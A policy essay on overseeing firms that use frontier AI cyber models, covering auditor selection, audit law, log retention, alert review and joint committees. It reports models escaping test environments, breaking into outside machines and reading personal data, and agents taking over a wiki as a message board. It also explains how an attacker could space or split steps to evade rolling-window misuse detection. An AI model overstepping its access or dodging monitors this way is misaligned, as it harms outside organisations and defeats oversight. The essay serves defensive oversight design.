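> The Administrator shall draw the Recipient's auditor at random from the approved list, after removing any firm with a conflict described in Schedule E. The auditor shall serve for three years. The Recipient may not dismiss the auditor, and may object only on the ground that the Administrator has missed a conflict.

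A public authority or a body shared by several providers would be a better administrator than a single provider. If a provider ran the draw, the auditor would depend on the provider instead of the recipient, and the provider also has reasons to prefer a clean report. The researchers and the regulator in Gujarat earned nothing from the plants, but a provider earns money from its recipients, and a bad audit could embarrass it, for example by showing that it ignored an alert. A shared body would have to keep each provider from learning who its rivals' customers are.

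The same body could run a fund that pays auditors a flat fee. In the tiered scheme above, full audits of the 100 riskiest recipients and limited reviews of 400 others would cost $32 million a year. Each recipient would pay the fund a standard charge for its tier, whatever the audit found. The fund would have to base the auditors' fee on an estimate of the hours the work takes. In Gujarat, the fee was nearly twice the average market price, so a fund that matched the cheapest offer would probably get poor work.

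Re-checks are probably easier for model use than for pollution. A plant's emissions change from week to week, so the engineers had to return quickly. A log stays the same if nobody tampers with it, so a second team can repeat the auditor's tests on the same 299 records months later. But neither team would see sessions deleted from the log, so the second team should also sample the provider's own records, where these exist.

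Suppose the second team repeats a random fifth of all audits. If an auditor falsifies one report, the team has a 20% chance of picking it. With five false reports, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and with ten it is about 89%. If re-checking a full audit cost half as much as the original, checking 20 of the 100 would cost $2 million, a tenth of the cost of the original audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen auditors of US public companies since 2002. That body decides who may do the work and can fine auditors.

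Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy, because it requires a right answer to compare their reports with. Two teams should agree on how many of the 299 security tests lacked a permission, but they might reasonably disagree about whether the firm had looked hard enough for incidents. The overseer could create some right answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, from Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. The overseer could similarly use the staged attacks that test screening software. One senior officer at the recipient would help add them to the log, and the auditor would earn a bonus for each one found. Paying for every finding would be a mistake, because auditors could then earn more by listing trivial faults.

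### Terms, working papers and clearance

A longer term gives an auditor time to learn a recipient's systems, but also to become too friendly with its staff. The DSA bars an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and bans fees that depend on the result. After Enron, three former heads of the US securities regulator urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't. Auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports under the old system, which had a three-year limit, so a limit probably does little if the company chooses the next auditor.

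A fixed term also doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for consulting work or a job afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction. But the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that one of its contributors has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the state's emergency services office. These moves aren't improper, but a two-year ban on everyone with recent industry experience would leave few people who could do the audits. A narrower rule could bar auditors only from working for, or auditing, a company they have recently dealt with.

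Re-checking also depends on the auditor's working papers. Without them, the federal reviewers could not have graded the Single Audits. A second team cannot check a test that the auditor was not allowed to write down, yet a bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let AI developers restrict note-taking and copying during an audit. Companies have good reasons to limit what an auditor takes away, so the access contract could require full notes but keep them on a locked system at the recipient's office, where the re-checker can read them. The recipient should not be able to read the notes, because they may show which records the auditor plans to sample next.

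An audit team in Gujarat had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team that audits a security firm's use of a cyber model needs someone who can tell an authorised test from a real break-in, someone who can test a fine-tuned model, and someone who can trace a permission back to the person who signed it. Few firms have all three, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or work in groups. The independence rules must then cover every subcontractor.

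The auditor would also handle lists of unpatched flaws, which would make its computers a target. Outside testers can also cause harm by accident. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, an AI testing firm, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor should therefore pass the same security checks as a recipient in the top tier. If the recipient is a defence body, the auditor may also need a government security clearance, so the administrator would need a separate, shorter list of auditors for those audits.

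### New York City's hiring audits

New York City required audits of AI tools before most governments did. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The employer chooses the auditor, but the city's rules exclude anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

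Few employers published anything in the first year. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

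In nearly all the published audits, the tool selected each group at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, which meets a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't apply to its tool and not published the audit.

That count is out of date, but a later review by the New York State Comptroller was not much more encouraging. The review, published in December 2025, covered the city's enforcement up to June of that year. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, partly because callers had trouble reaching it. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations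 among the same companies.

The independence rules made little difference here because so few audits appeared. An access contract can avoid this by letting the provider decide who needs an audit. A recipient that thinks it is exempt should have to file a signed statement giving its reasons, so that filing nothing is always a breach. The comptroller's review also suggests that someone should re-check the overseer, and a public authority could do this by re-examining a sample of the recipients that a provider has cleared.

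### Audit firms that use the models themselves

Some of the firms with the best skills for these audits are recipients themselves. The sixteen Daybreak partners listed by Help Net Security in August 2026 include EY, KPMG and PwC, three of the world's largest accounting firms. All three would be obvious candidates to audit other recipients, and EY and KPMG audit online platforms under the DSA. The list also includes NCC Group and SpecterOps, which specialise in breaking into clients' systems with permission.

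Independence rules would have to exclude several kinds of work.

- A firm must not audit its own use of a model, or that of its affiliates. The big accounting firms are networks of legally separate national firms, so the rule should treat a whole network as one firm. Otherwise KPMG in one country could audit KPMG in another.
- A firm must not audit a client for which it has used the model. If PwC tested a bank's network with a Daybreak model and then audited the bank's model use, it would be judging its own work.
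- A firm must not audit a competitor in the same programme. EY would learn about KPMG's clients and methods, and if KPMG also audited EY, each would have a reason to go easy on the other.
- A firm must not audit recipients on behalf of a provider whose models it sells services with. A Daybreak partner relies on OpenAI for access, so it might hesitate to report that OpenAI had failed to act on a warning.
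- A firm must not sell a recipient the repairs that its own audit recommends.

A firm that already earns fees for auditing the recipient's financial accounts could be reluctant to risk those fees over a model audit. It may earn $10 million a year from the accounts and $200,000 from the model audit. Random assignment wouldn't solve this, so the administrator should remove such firms before the draw.

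Together, these rules would bar all sixteen Daybreak partners from auditing other Daybreak recipients. Deloitte, which wasn't among the sixteen, would remain eligible, as would smaller accounting firms, universities and non-profit testers, but they might not have enough trained people. People who use a cyber model every day are also likely to know best how someone could misuse it.

Excluding partners from doing audits seems better than allowing them if they disclose their interests, though there is a case for that softer rule. Disclosure is useful to a reader who can go elsewhere, but everyone in Gujarat knew that the plants paid their auditors, and the reports were still false. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, but they also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. An audit team could still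 consult a partner's specialist on technical questions, without giving that person any say in the conclusions.

### What current law and pledges cover

Most American rules on AI audits concern the companies that build frontier models. Illinois passed the strictest state law in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors.

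California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither law requires recipients to be audited. But if the ban covers audits of how a company uses a model, a firm that audited a Californian hospital's use of Claude would have to register.

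The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies that had also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need an outside audit every year. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

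Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have to report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The department could order another assessment to check the first, and could revoke a verifier's licence.

The bill allows re-checks and punishes bad auditors, but unlike the Gujarat reforms, it would still let developers choose their own auditor or verifier, and it creates no central fund to pay them. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may persuade more firms to enter a new market, but it would give verifiers less reason to be careful.

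The bill's audit duties would reach very few recipients. Its definition of a frontier model counts both original training and later fine-tuning, so a recipient that fine-tunes a frontier model may, on a broad reading, have trained one itself. But only a very large company would also meet the $1 billion spending test. Companies that only use other companies' AI tools would face the lightest requirements, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

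The bill could still affect a recipient in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend it, and the suspension would cover fine-tuned versions unless the order said otherwise. A hospital group could therefore lose its tuned model even if no auditor had ever looked at how the group used it.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. States could still require audits of companies that only deploy a model, such as a bank that uses one as supplied. But the bill defines a developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, so a bank that fine-tunes one might be exempt from new state audits and also too small for the federal one. Fine-tuning would then reduce oversight of the bank, even though it can increase the risk.

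That part of the bill may change. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but no new bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

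In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. As described, the accord covers its signatories, not their customers. Campaigners for stricter rules have mostly focused on the same companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

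OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will conduct two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its trained models.

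Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, though they will also publish their findings. Goodfire is therefore partly a consultant and would be a poor choice to audit the same models later.

The assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessor needs. Most outside auditors of AI companies have had much less access, but OpenAI chose these assessors and they are assessing its own models.

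| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who must have an audit | Effect on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers, every year | None, unless they count as developers |
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody; it starts work on standards for verifiers | Auditors of recipients could use the standards |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Nobody; it bans unregistered AI auditors | May limit who can audit them |
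| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large frontier developers, every year | Emergency orders; audits only for the very largest |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies that signed | None |
| OpenAI's four agreements | Contracts | OpenAI | None |

Any audit of the Daybreak partners would therefore have to be based on OpenAI's contracts with them. OpenAI could appoint a fifth assessor to examine how the partners use its cyber models. The assessor would need to read the partners' logs and client agreements, so OpenAI would first have to make sure its partner contracts give it the right to share both.

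## Usage logs and automated alerts between audits

An assessor who read the Daybreak partners' logs once a year would find out about most misuse long after it had ended. Suppose a thief steals a password from a security firm on 3 March and uses the firm's account for nine days. Under the quarterly covenant sketched earlier, the firm's next report is due on 30 April, about seven weeks after the thief has gone, and it will mention the theft only if someone at the firm has noticed. The 72-hour notice doesn't help, because the 72 hours start when an employee first suspects something. The auditor comes the following January. US grant audits can be slower still, with decisions that can take 27 months.

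Catching someone who misuses an account between audits requires monitoring the account while it is in use. Software can check each request as it arrives and then discard it, which protects privacy and stops plainly dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. One account might ask for a list of a company's public web addresses, another might ask why a login script keeps failing, and a third might ask the model to tidy a file of names. Plenty of people make such requests for good reasons, but if all three concern the same company in the same week, they look like preparation for a break-in.

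In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The case shows that this kind of misuse happens, but not how long a provider has to keep logs. Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for how much misuse stored logs reveal that request-by-request checks miss.

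### The retention dispute of 2026

Before June 2026, eligible organisations could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention. On 9 June, the company ended this option for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, a general-release model of the same class as Mythos. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic said it then deleted them unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

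Anthropic predicted in a report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to ...", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. The loudest complaints came from regulated industries such as banking, healthcare and law. Even where the storage is lawful, a bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a supplier hold a customer's data for a limited purpose under a proper contract,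 so Willing's claim that this kind of storage violates the GDPR is too strong.

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors customers' use for safety without OpenAI keeping their prompts and outputs. The Stack reports that customers can store the data on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also testing what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model is processing them. Any monitoring software would then have to run inside the hidden environment, and OpenAI would know only what the software passed on.

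Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Customers would keep the logs themselves, and Anthropic's software would search them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic said in the same announcement that zero data retention was insufficient for catching the most sophisticated misuse, but these customers used the models this way for nearly twelve weeks before the public beta opened on 23 November.

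Anthropic may have reasonably accepted this risk for a few months, since its checks on individual requests stayed in place. But the episode suggests that a provider will struggle to keep a strict monitoring term while a rival offers a looser one. Customers' objections and OpenAI's offer came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. If competition was the main pressure, a public authority could reduce it by setting one minimum logging period for every provider.

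### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divides the work

Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. The main idea is that the customer keeps the records and software supplied by Anthropic searches them. The table shows what the provider gives up with each part.

| Task | Who does it | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
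| Storing prompts and outputs | The customer, in its own cloud account | It can't recover a log that the customer deletes |
| Holding the encryption keys | The customer | It can't open the stored conversations |
| Running detection | Anthropic's software; on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates it | Its staff see results, never the text behind them |
| Receiving the alert | The customer, with a shorter alert to Anthropic | It knows that something looked wrong, but little more |
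| Reviewing the alert | The customer's own staff | It has to rely on the customer's answer |

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that the file gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the transcripts concerned, but none of their text. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Customers on Anthropic's own platform have seven calendar days to do this.

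The September announcement mentioned only alerts to the customer. In the November version, Anthropic also receives an alert and a reply, which makes the system considerably more useful to an overseer than the announcement suggested.

It is less clear how the customer's team reads a flagged conversation. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the system stores the logs in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Abdullahi writes that the staff review the flagged transcripts. Both can be true if the staff look up the ID in their own records, or if Anthropic provides a tool for opening single transcripts. A customer that keeps no other record should find out whether such a tool exists before it relies on the system.

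Anthropic says the software examines a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give the window's length. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that an attacker could hide by spacing activity out. If the window were 30 days and an alert needed five related steps, an attacker who took one step every eight days would never have more than four in the window. A twelve-step attack would then take 88 days, which would give the victim more time to repair the flaw. But the attacker could finish in 40 days by splitting the steps evenly between two providers that don't see each other's logs and taking one step every eight days with each.

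The beta does not cover files that customers upload, results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. It also excludes workspaces set up for US health privacy rules, so a hospital may be unable to use it for the records it worries about most. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come. In early December the beta did not yet cover Anthropic's cyber programme, where close monitoring matters most, although Anthropic had by then made the safeguards a condition of joining the programme through Amazon Bedrock.

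### Ten thousand false alarms

Storing the logs costs little compared with handling the alerts. The numbers below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that monitors for very rare events.

An organisation might log ten million sessions in a month, ten of which are misuse. A detector that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions would be excellent for real software. On average, it would flag 9.9 of the misuse sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, even though the detector would be right about 99.9% of all sessions.

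If a person needs 15 minutes to judge each flag, finding ten cases among the month's flags takes about 2,500 hours. That is full-time work for 17 people at 150 hours a month each.

| Share of misuse caught | Share of harmless sessions flagged | Real flags | False flags | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 2 |
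| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 1,000 | 2 |

Staffing depends almost entirely on the rate of false flags, so a provider under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. The last row shows that this could leave half the attacks undetected. The team would be as small as in the row above, so nobody would notice the difference from the workload.

A better way to reduce the number of flags is to have a second program re-examine each one. If it dismissed 95% of the false flags and wrongly dismissed 10% of the real ones, about 500 false flags and nine real ones would remain, which one person could read in a month. This would miss one more attack, and the calculation assumes that the second program doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

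Looking at whole accounts instead of single sessions also helps, which is another reason to keep logs. If the ten million sessions come from 100,000 accounts, and one account produced all ten bad sessions, a detector with the same error rates raises about 100 false flags and one correct one. Five or six people can review these, even if each flagged account takes a full day. But if the detector misses the bad account, it misses all ten bad sessions.

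False alarms are likely to be more common at security firms, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of a bank's sessions might wrongly flag many times that share of a penetration tester's.

Sending flags to customers divides the review work among them. If 2,000 recipients shared 10,000 false flags a month, each would get five, or 75 minutes' work. But the average recipient would see a real flag only about once in 17 years. After seeing only false alerts, its reviewers would probably start closing them unread.

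### Who should read the flags

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is well suited to cases where someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Individual requests made with a stolen key look ordinary, so the theft shows up only as a change in behaviour. The customer can judge an alert far better than Anthropic can. If an employee's account ran 400 sessions on Sunday night, for example, a bank can find out in minutes whether the employee was at work, and can cancel the account.

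Seven days is a long time for a thief to have access, so customers should treat signs of theft as urgent whatever the formal deadline. Anthropic's cyber programme also limits the damage by requiring organisations to replace API keys (the secret codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, its lowest tier bans long-lived keys altogether.

Sending alerts to the firm being monitored works well when a dishonest employee at an honest firm misuses the model or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, but badly when the firm itself is the wrongdoer. For example, if a security firm were illegally selling the flaws it finds, its managers would receive the alert, along with the transcript numbers, and close the case as a false alarm.

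For each alert, Anthropic would see the category of harm and the recipient's reply. It would learn almost nothing from the reply, because honest recipients also close nearly every case as a false alarm. It could learn more by counting each recipient's alerts. Suppose 2,000 similar recipients each get an average of five false alerts a month, and all ten real alerts come from one of them. That recipient will have about 15. An honest recipient would reach 15 or more by chance about once in 4,400 months, so in a typical month this one would stand out. A recipient with a single real alert would have about six, which is not unusual. In practice, recipients differ a lot in size and type of work, so Anthropic would do better to compare each one with its own past alert counts.

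Anthropic's checks on individual requests still apply and give it some protection against a dishonest customer, but it has deliberately loosened those checks in the cyber programmes. The stored log therefore matters most for the recipients that could do the most damage. If those recipients keep the log and review the alerts themselves, nobody outside their own organisation reads a suspicious session.

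The customers still have a strong case. In the example, a provider that reviewed every flag itself would have its staff read 10,000 innocent conversations a month to find ten cases of misuse. Some would contain privileged legal advice, unpublished financial results or drug-safety reports, which rules often restrict who may see. The customers' own staff have the training and clearance to read such material. A provider that stored everyone's conversations would also be an attractive target for thieves. AI companies also increasingly compete with some of their customers, who would not want a competitor reading their conversations.

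These objections are mostly to the provider reading the logs, so someone else might be able to do it. In September, Anthropic described customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, which suggests that a contract could allow the first two and still require an outside person to review some flags. That person could come from the body that selects auditors at random, work on the customer's premises, and hold whatever clearance the customer's own reviewers need. This would be excessive for most recipients, but for the 100 with the riskiest access it would close the gap at a modest cost.

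> For each Safety Case in a category listed in Schedule F, the Recipient shall let the Reviewer read the flagged transcripts within two working days. The Reviewer shall tell the Provider only whether the case is misuse, harmless or unclear. The Recipient shall not let anyone review an alert about their own account.

Outside review of alerts matters most at small firms. In a company of three people, the person who reviews the alerts may well have caused them, and the outside reviewer may be the only independent person available.

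### Two failures of access

Two incidents in 2026 show how long improper access can last and who tends to discover it. Neither published account credits an automated alert with the discovery.

In April, within weeks of the launch of Project Glasswing, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without permission and gave colleagues access too. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, the small group asked the model only for simple things, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The article describes the group as still having access, but it doesn't give the date of the first access or explain when or how Anthropic found out.

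The group in this case wasn't approved to use the model, but it didn't attack anyone, so a detector that looks for attacks would have found nothing. A provider can check for unapproved use by comparing the people and devices on each account with the approved list. This should produce few false alarms, since people who aren't on the list rarely have a good reason to use the model. In a programme of about 50 organisations, someone could have done this check by hand every day.

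The incident also strengthens the customers' argument, because people reached Mythos through a contractor even though Anthropic had restricted it more tightly than any of its earlier models. A bank might reasonably ask whether its stored conversations would be safer.

The other failures happened at Irregular, the testing firm whose misconfigurations affected models from three developers. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but some entered the systems of real companies.

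In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into outside organisations. On 9 September it added a fourth, from January, which shows how slowly such incidents can come to light. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) doesn't name the firm that ran the January test, so it may not have been Irregular. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on an impossible exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It reached an outsider's machine, took administrator control and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model had used up its token allowance.

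Anthropic found the case by searching old transcripts and disclosed it about eight months after it happened. Its first search, in which AI agents reviewed 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the wider search was better than the first at recognising such cases.

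The search was possible because the January transcripts still existed in the summer. If Anthropic had applied its 30-day rule for customers to its own tests, the transcripts would have been deleted by early March. Thirty days may be enough for live alerts, but it is far too short for searching later for something nobody knew about at the time. A recipient in a cyber programme could keep full text for a year on its own storage. This would meet most privacy objections to a longer period, because the provider would hold none of the text.

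Outsiders sometimes notice a model's odd behaviour before the provider says anything. Muncaster also reports that agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, and independent researchers counted about 18,000 posts. Providers and recipients should therefore publish an address where anyone can report odd behaviour by a model, and the auditor should read the reports.

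### What is left for the auditor

Continuous monitoring is used to find a handful of bad sessions among millions, the task for which random sampling works worst. The auditor still has to confirm that monitoring covered everything it should have and that people dealt with what it found.

To check that the logs cover every session, the auditor can start by comparing them with the provider's bill. If Anthropic charged a firm for a million sessions and the firm's storage holds records of 990,000, the firm has to account for the other 10,000. Some may belong to services that the safeguards don't cover, and the auditor should find out who kept records of those. Others may have been lost in a fault. The worrying possibility is that staff deleted them. Staff can't read the stored files directly, but a Safety Case gives them the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, which may be all they need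 to delete the right ones.

The contract should require storage that prevents anyone, including the firm's administrators, from deleting a log before a fixed date. Large cloud services offer this as a setting. The auditor should get the history of that setting from the cloud company, because the firm controls its own audit logs. The same history would show whether someone had withdrawn the encryption key for a weekend, when the software could not have read anything.

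The 30-day retention period is too short for a yearly audit. The contract should set a longer period for all logs, or at least for flagged conversations.

> The Recipient shall keep every flagged transcript, and all sessions by the same account in the 30 days before the flag, for three years. For each Safety Case it shall record who reviewed the case, when, what they checked and why they closed it.

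To test how the firm handled its flags, the auditor compares Anthropic's list of alerts with the firm's list of cases. The lists should match, and any alert without a case is a finding. An average recipient in the example gets about 60 flags a year, so the auditor can reread all of them in two working days. A large firm may have thousands, but a random sample of 299 will show whether late or careless reviews are common. The auditor should look especially at cases that someone closed within a minute of opening them, and at any that the account's own user closed.

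Most reviewers will never have seen a real attack, so rereading old cases won't show how they would react to one. The staged attacks described earlier can test this too, if someone runs them live from an ordinary account. If no alert appears, the detector is at fault and the provider has to repair it. If an alert appears and the reviewer closes it as a false alarm, the firm needs to retrain or replace its reviewers. If the reviewer spots the attack but the firm tells Anthropic that the case was harmless, the auditor has caught the firm making a false report.

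## Running a joint committee of provider and recipient

A joint committee gives the provider and the firm a regular meeting to decide how to respond to audit findings. If an auditor finds that the firm's reviewer closed a staged attack as a false alarm, for example, the committee can decide whether the firm needs a new reviewer, fewer approved uses or just a day's training. If the provider decided alone, it would know little about the firm's work, and the firm might dispute the facts. Meeting regularly lets both sides settle such questions before they become arguments about whether the firm keeps its access.

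Committees use a lot of staff time. Suppose a provider with 2,000 recipients sent three people to a quarterly meeting with each one, and each person spent a day preparing for and attending each meeting. The meetings would take 24,000 working days a year, or about 110 full-time staff. Committees for only the 100 recipients with the riskiest access would take five or six full-time staff.

### How drug companies run joint projects

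The best-documented joint committees are in drug development. A small biotechnology firm often discovers a drug and then signs an agreement with a larger company that can pay for the trials and sell the product. The two stay independent, and neither can give orders to the other's staff, so many of these agreements set up a joint steering committee.

A typical agreement gives each company the same number of seats, often three, but only one vote, so neither gains by sending more people. The committee usually meets every quarter and acts only when both companies agree. If they can't agree, the question goes to two named executives, often the chief executives, who might have 30 days to settle it. If the executives can't settle it, many contracts let one company decide, depending on the subject. In a drug partnership, for example, the larger company might decide how to run a trial that it pays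 for, while the biotech firm decides how to make the active ingredient. The deciding company usually can't use this power to change the contract or to make the other spend more than the agreed budget.

Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Administrative Interfaces*, study this mix of shared decisions and fallbacks that let one partner decide alone. They note that consensus helps partners coordinate and share knowledge but can also cause deadlocks that delay urgent decisions. They argue that partners are more likely to give a committee authority when they need to coordinate joint work.

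Devarakonda and Reuer (2018), in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations*, found that committees with clearly defined authority helped knowledge flow between biotech partners within the scope of their alliance. Partners also worry about leaks, and *When friends are near foes* suggests using a steering committee to guard against know-how leaking to rivals located near a partner. An AI provider has a similar worry about a consultancy that also works for a competing AI company, so the contract should list what each side must tell the committee and what it may withhold.

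The balance of power affects the terms. In a sample of 390 alliances between US biotech and pharmaceutical companies, Farazi, Gopalakrishnan and Perez-Luño found that biotech firms with deeper technological resources were more likely to keep their equity. This finding is about ownership rather than committees, but a frontier AI provider also has technology that few others can supply, so it can probably insist on the final say on most matters. Small recipients may struggle to use their committee seats. In a study of 199 biotech firms in Germany and the UK, Haeussler (2012) points out that young technology firms may lack the time, skills or resources to monitor their partners.

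An access agreement should schedule a yearly review of its terms, oversight committee and monitoring, because a new model can make a previously harmless use risky. *Post-formation dynamics in strategic alliances* (Reuer, Zollo and Singh, 2002) examines how biotech partners alter these arrangements once an alliance is running.

Joint committees in drug partnerships have a serious limitation as a guide to AI access. If a drug fails, both companies lose money, so each has a reason to bring bad news to the committee. But much of the harm from a misused AI model falls on outsiders, so an AI committee needs at least one member who earns nothing from the access.

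### Choosing the members

Each company could send the manager whose team works with the model, a security or compliance officer, and an executive who can stop a project without asking anyone. Without the executive, members will have to keep checking with their bosses. If all the members are executives, they will soon start sending their deputies instead. The provider shouldn't send the salesperson who looks after the account, whose pay may depend on the recipient using the model more.

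The outside members should represent people whom misuse could hurt, such as the hospitals whose networks a security firm tests. The body that draws auditors at random could also appoint these members and pay them for a fixed term. A regulator might prefer to send an observer rather than a voting member, since an official who had voted for a decision would find it awkward to punish a company for following it. Biotech research partnerships provide a precedent. The dissertation *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance* reports that investing companies sometimes get a seat on their partner's board, either with a vote or only as an observer.

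The Global Fund's experience shows that outside members don't guarantee good oversight. The fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It has no country offices, so it relies on national committees of officials, charities, donors and people living with the diseases. Each committee nominates organisations to receive the fund's grants and then oversees them. In an audit, the fund's inspector general reviewed the papers of 50 committees (Global Fund, 2016).

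| What the auditors found | Share of committees |
|---|---|
| No oversight body, although the fund required one | 10% |
| A conflict-of-interest policy that did not cover all members, or did not make them withdraw from decisions | 62% |
| No evidence in a year's minutes that the committee had applied its conflict procedures | 48% |
| No proper effort to get feedback from non-members and people affected by the diseases | 62% |
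| No oversight report shared with the fund and others in the past six months | 58% |

In the auditors' survey, 93% of the committees that replied said they had a policy on conflicts of interest, but 38% of the members who replied said that colleagues didn't always declare their conflicts. A later audit by the Global Fund (2024) found that the chair of Benin's committee, who was also president of the organisation that received the grant, had voted in the process that selected that organisation.

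Conflict-of-interest declarations are weak protection if nobody checks them. *Conflict of interest in EU cohesion and agricultural spending* (European Court of Auditors, 2023) looked at Germany, Hungary, Malta and Romania and found that officials' declarations were the most common safeguard. Ministers, who help decide how to spend the money, did not have to make them before important steps such as granting subsidies. Romania publishes a yearly declaration from every civil servant, but its integrity agency doesn't verify these declarations unless it opens an investigation. In Luxembourg, an agriculture ministry employee passed confidential land data to his wife, a farmer, who claimed subsidies for the land. He had not told his manager about the conflict.

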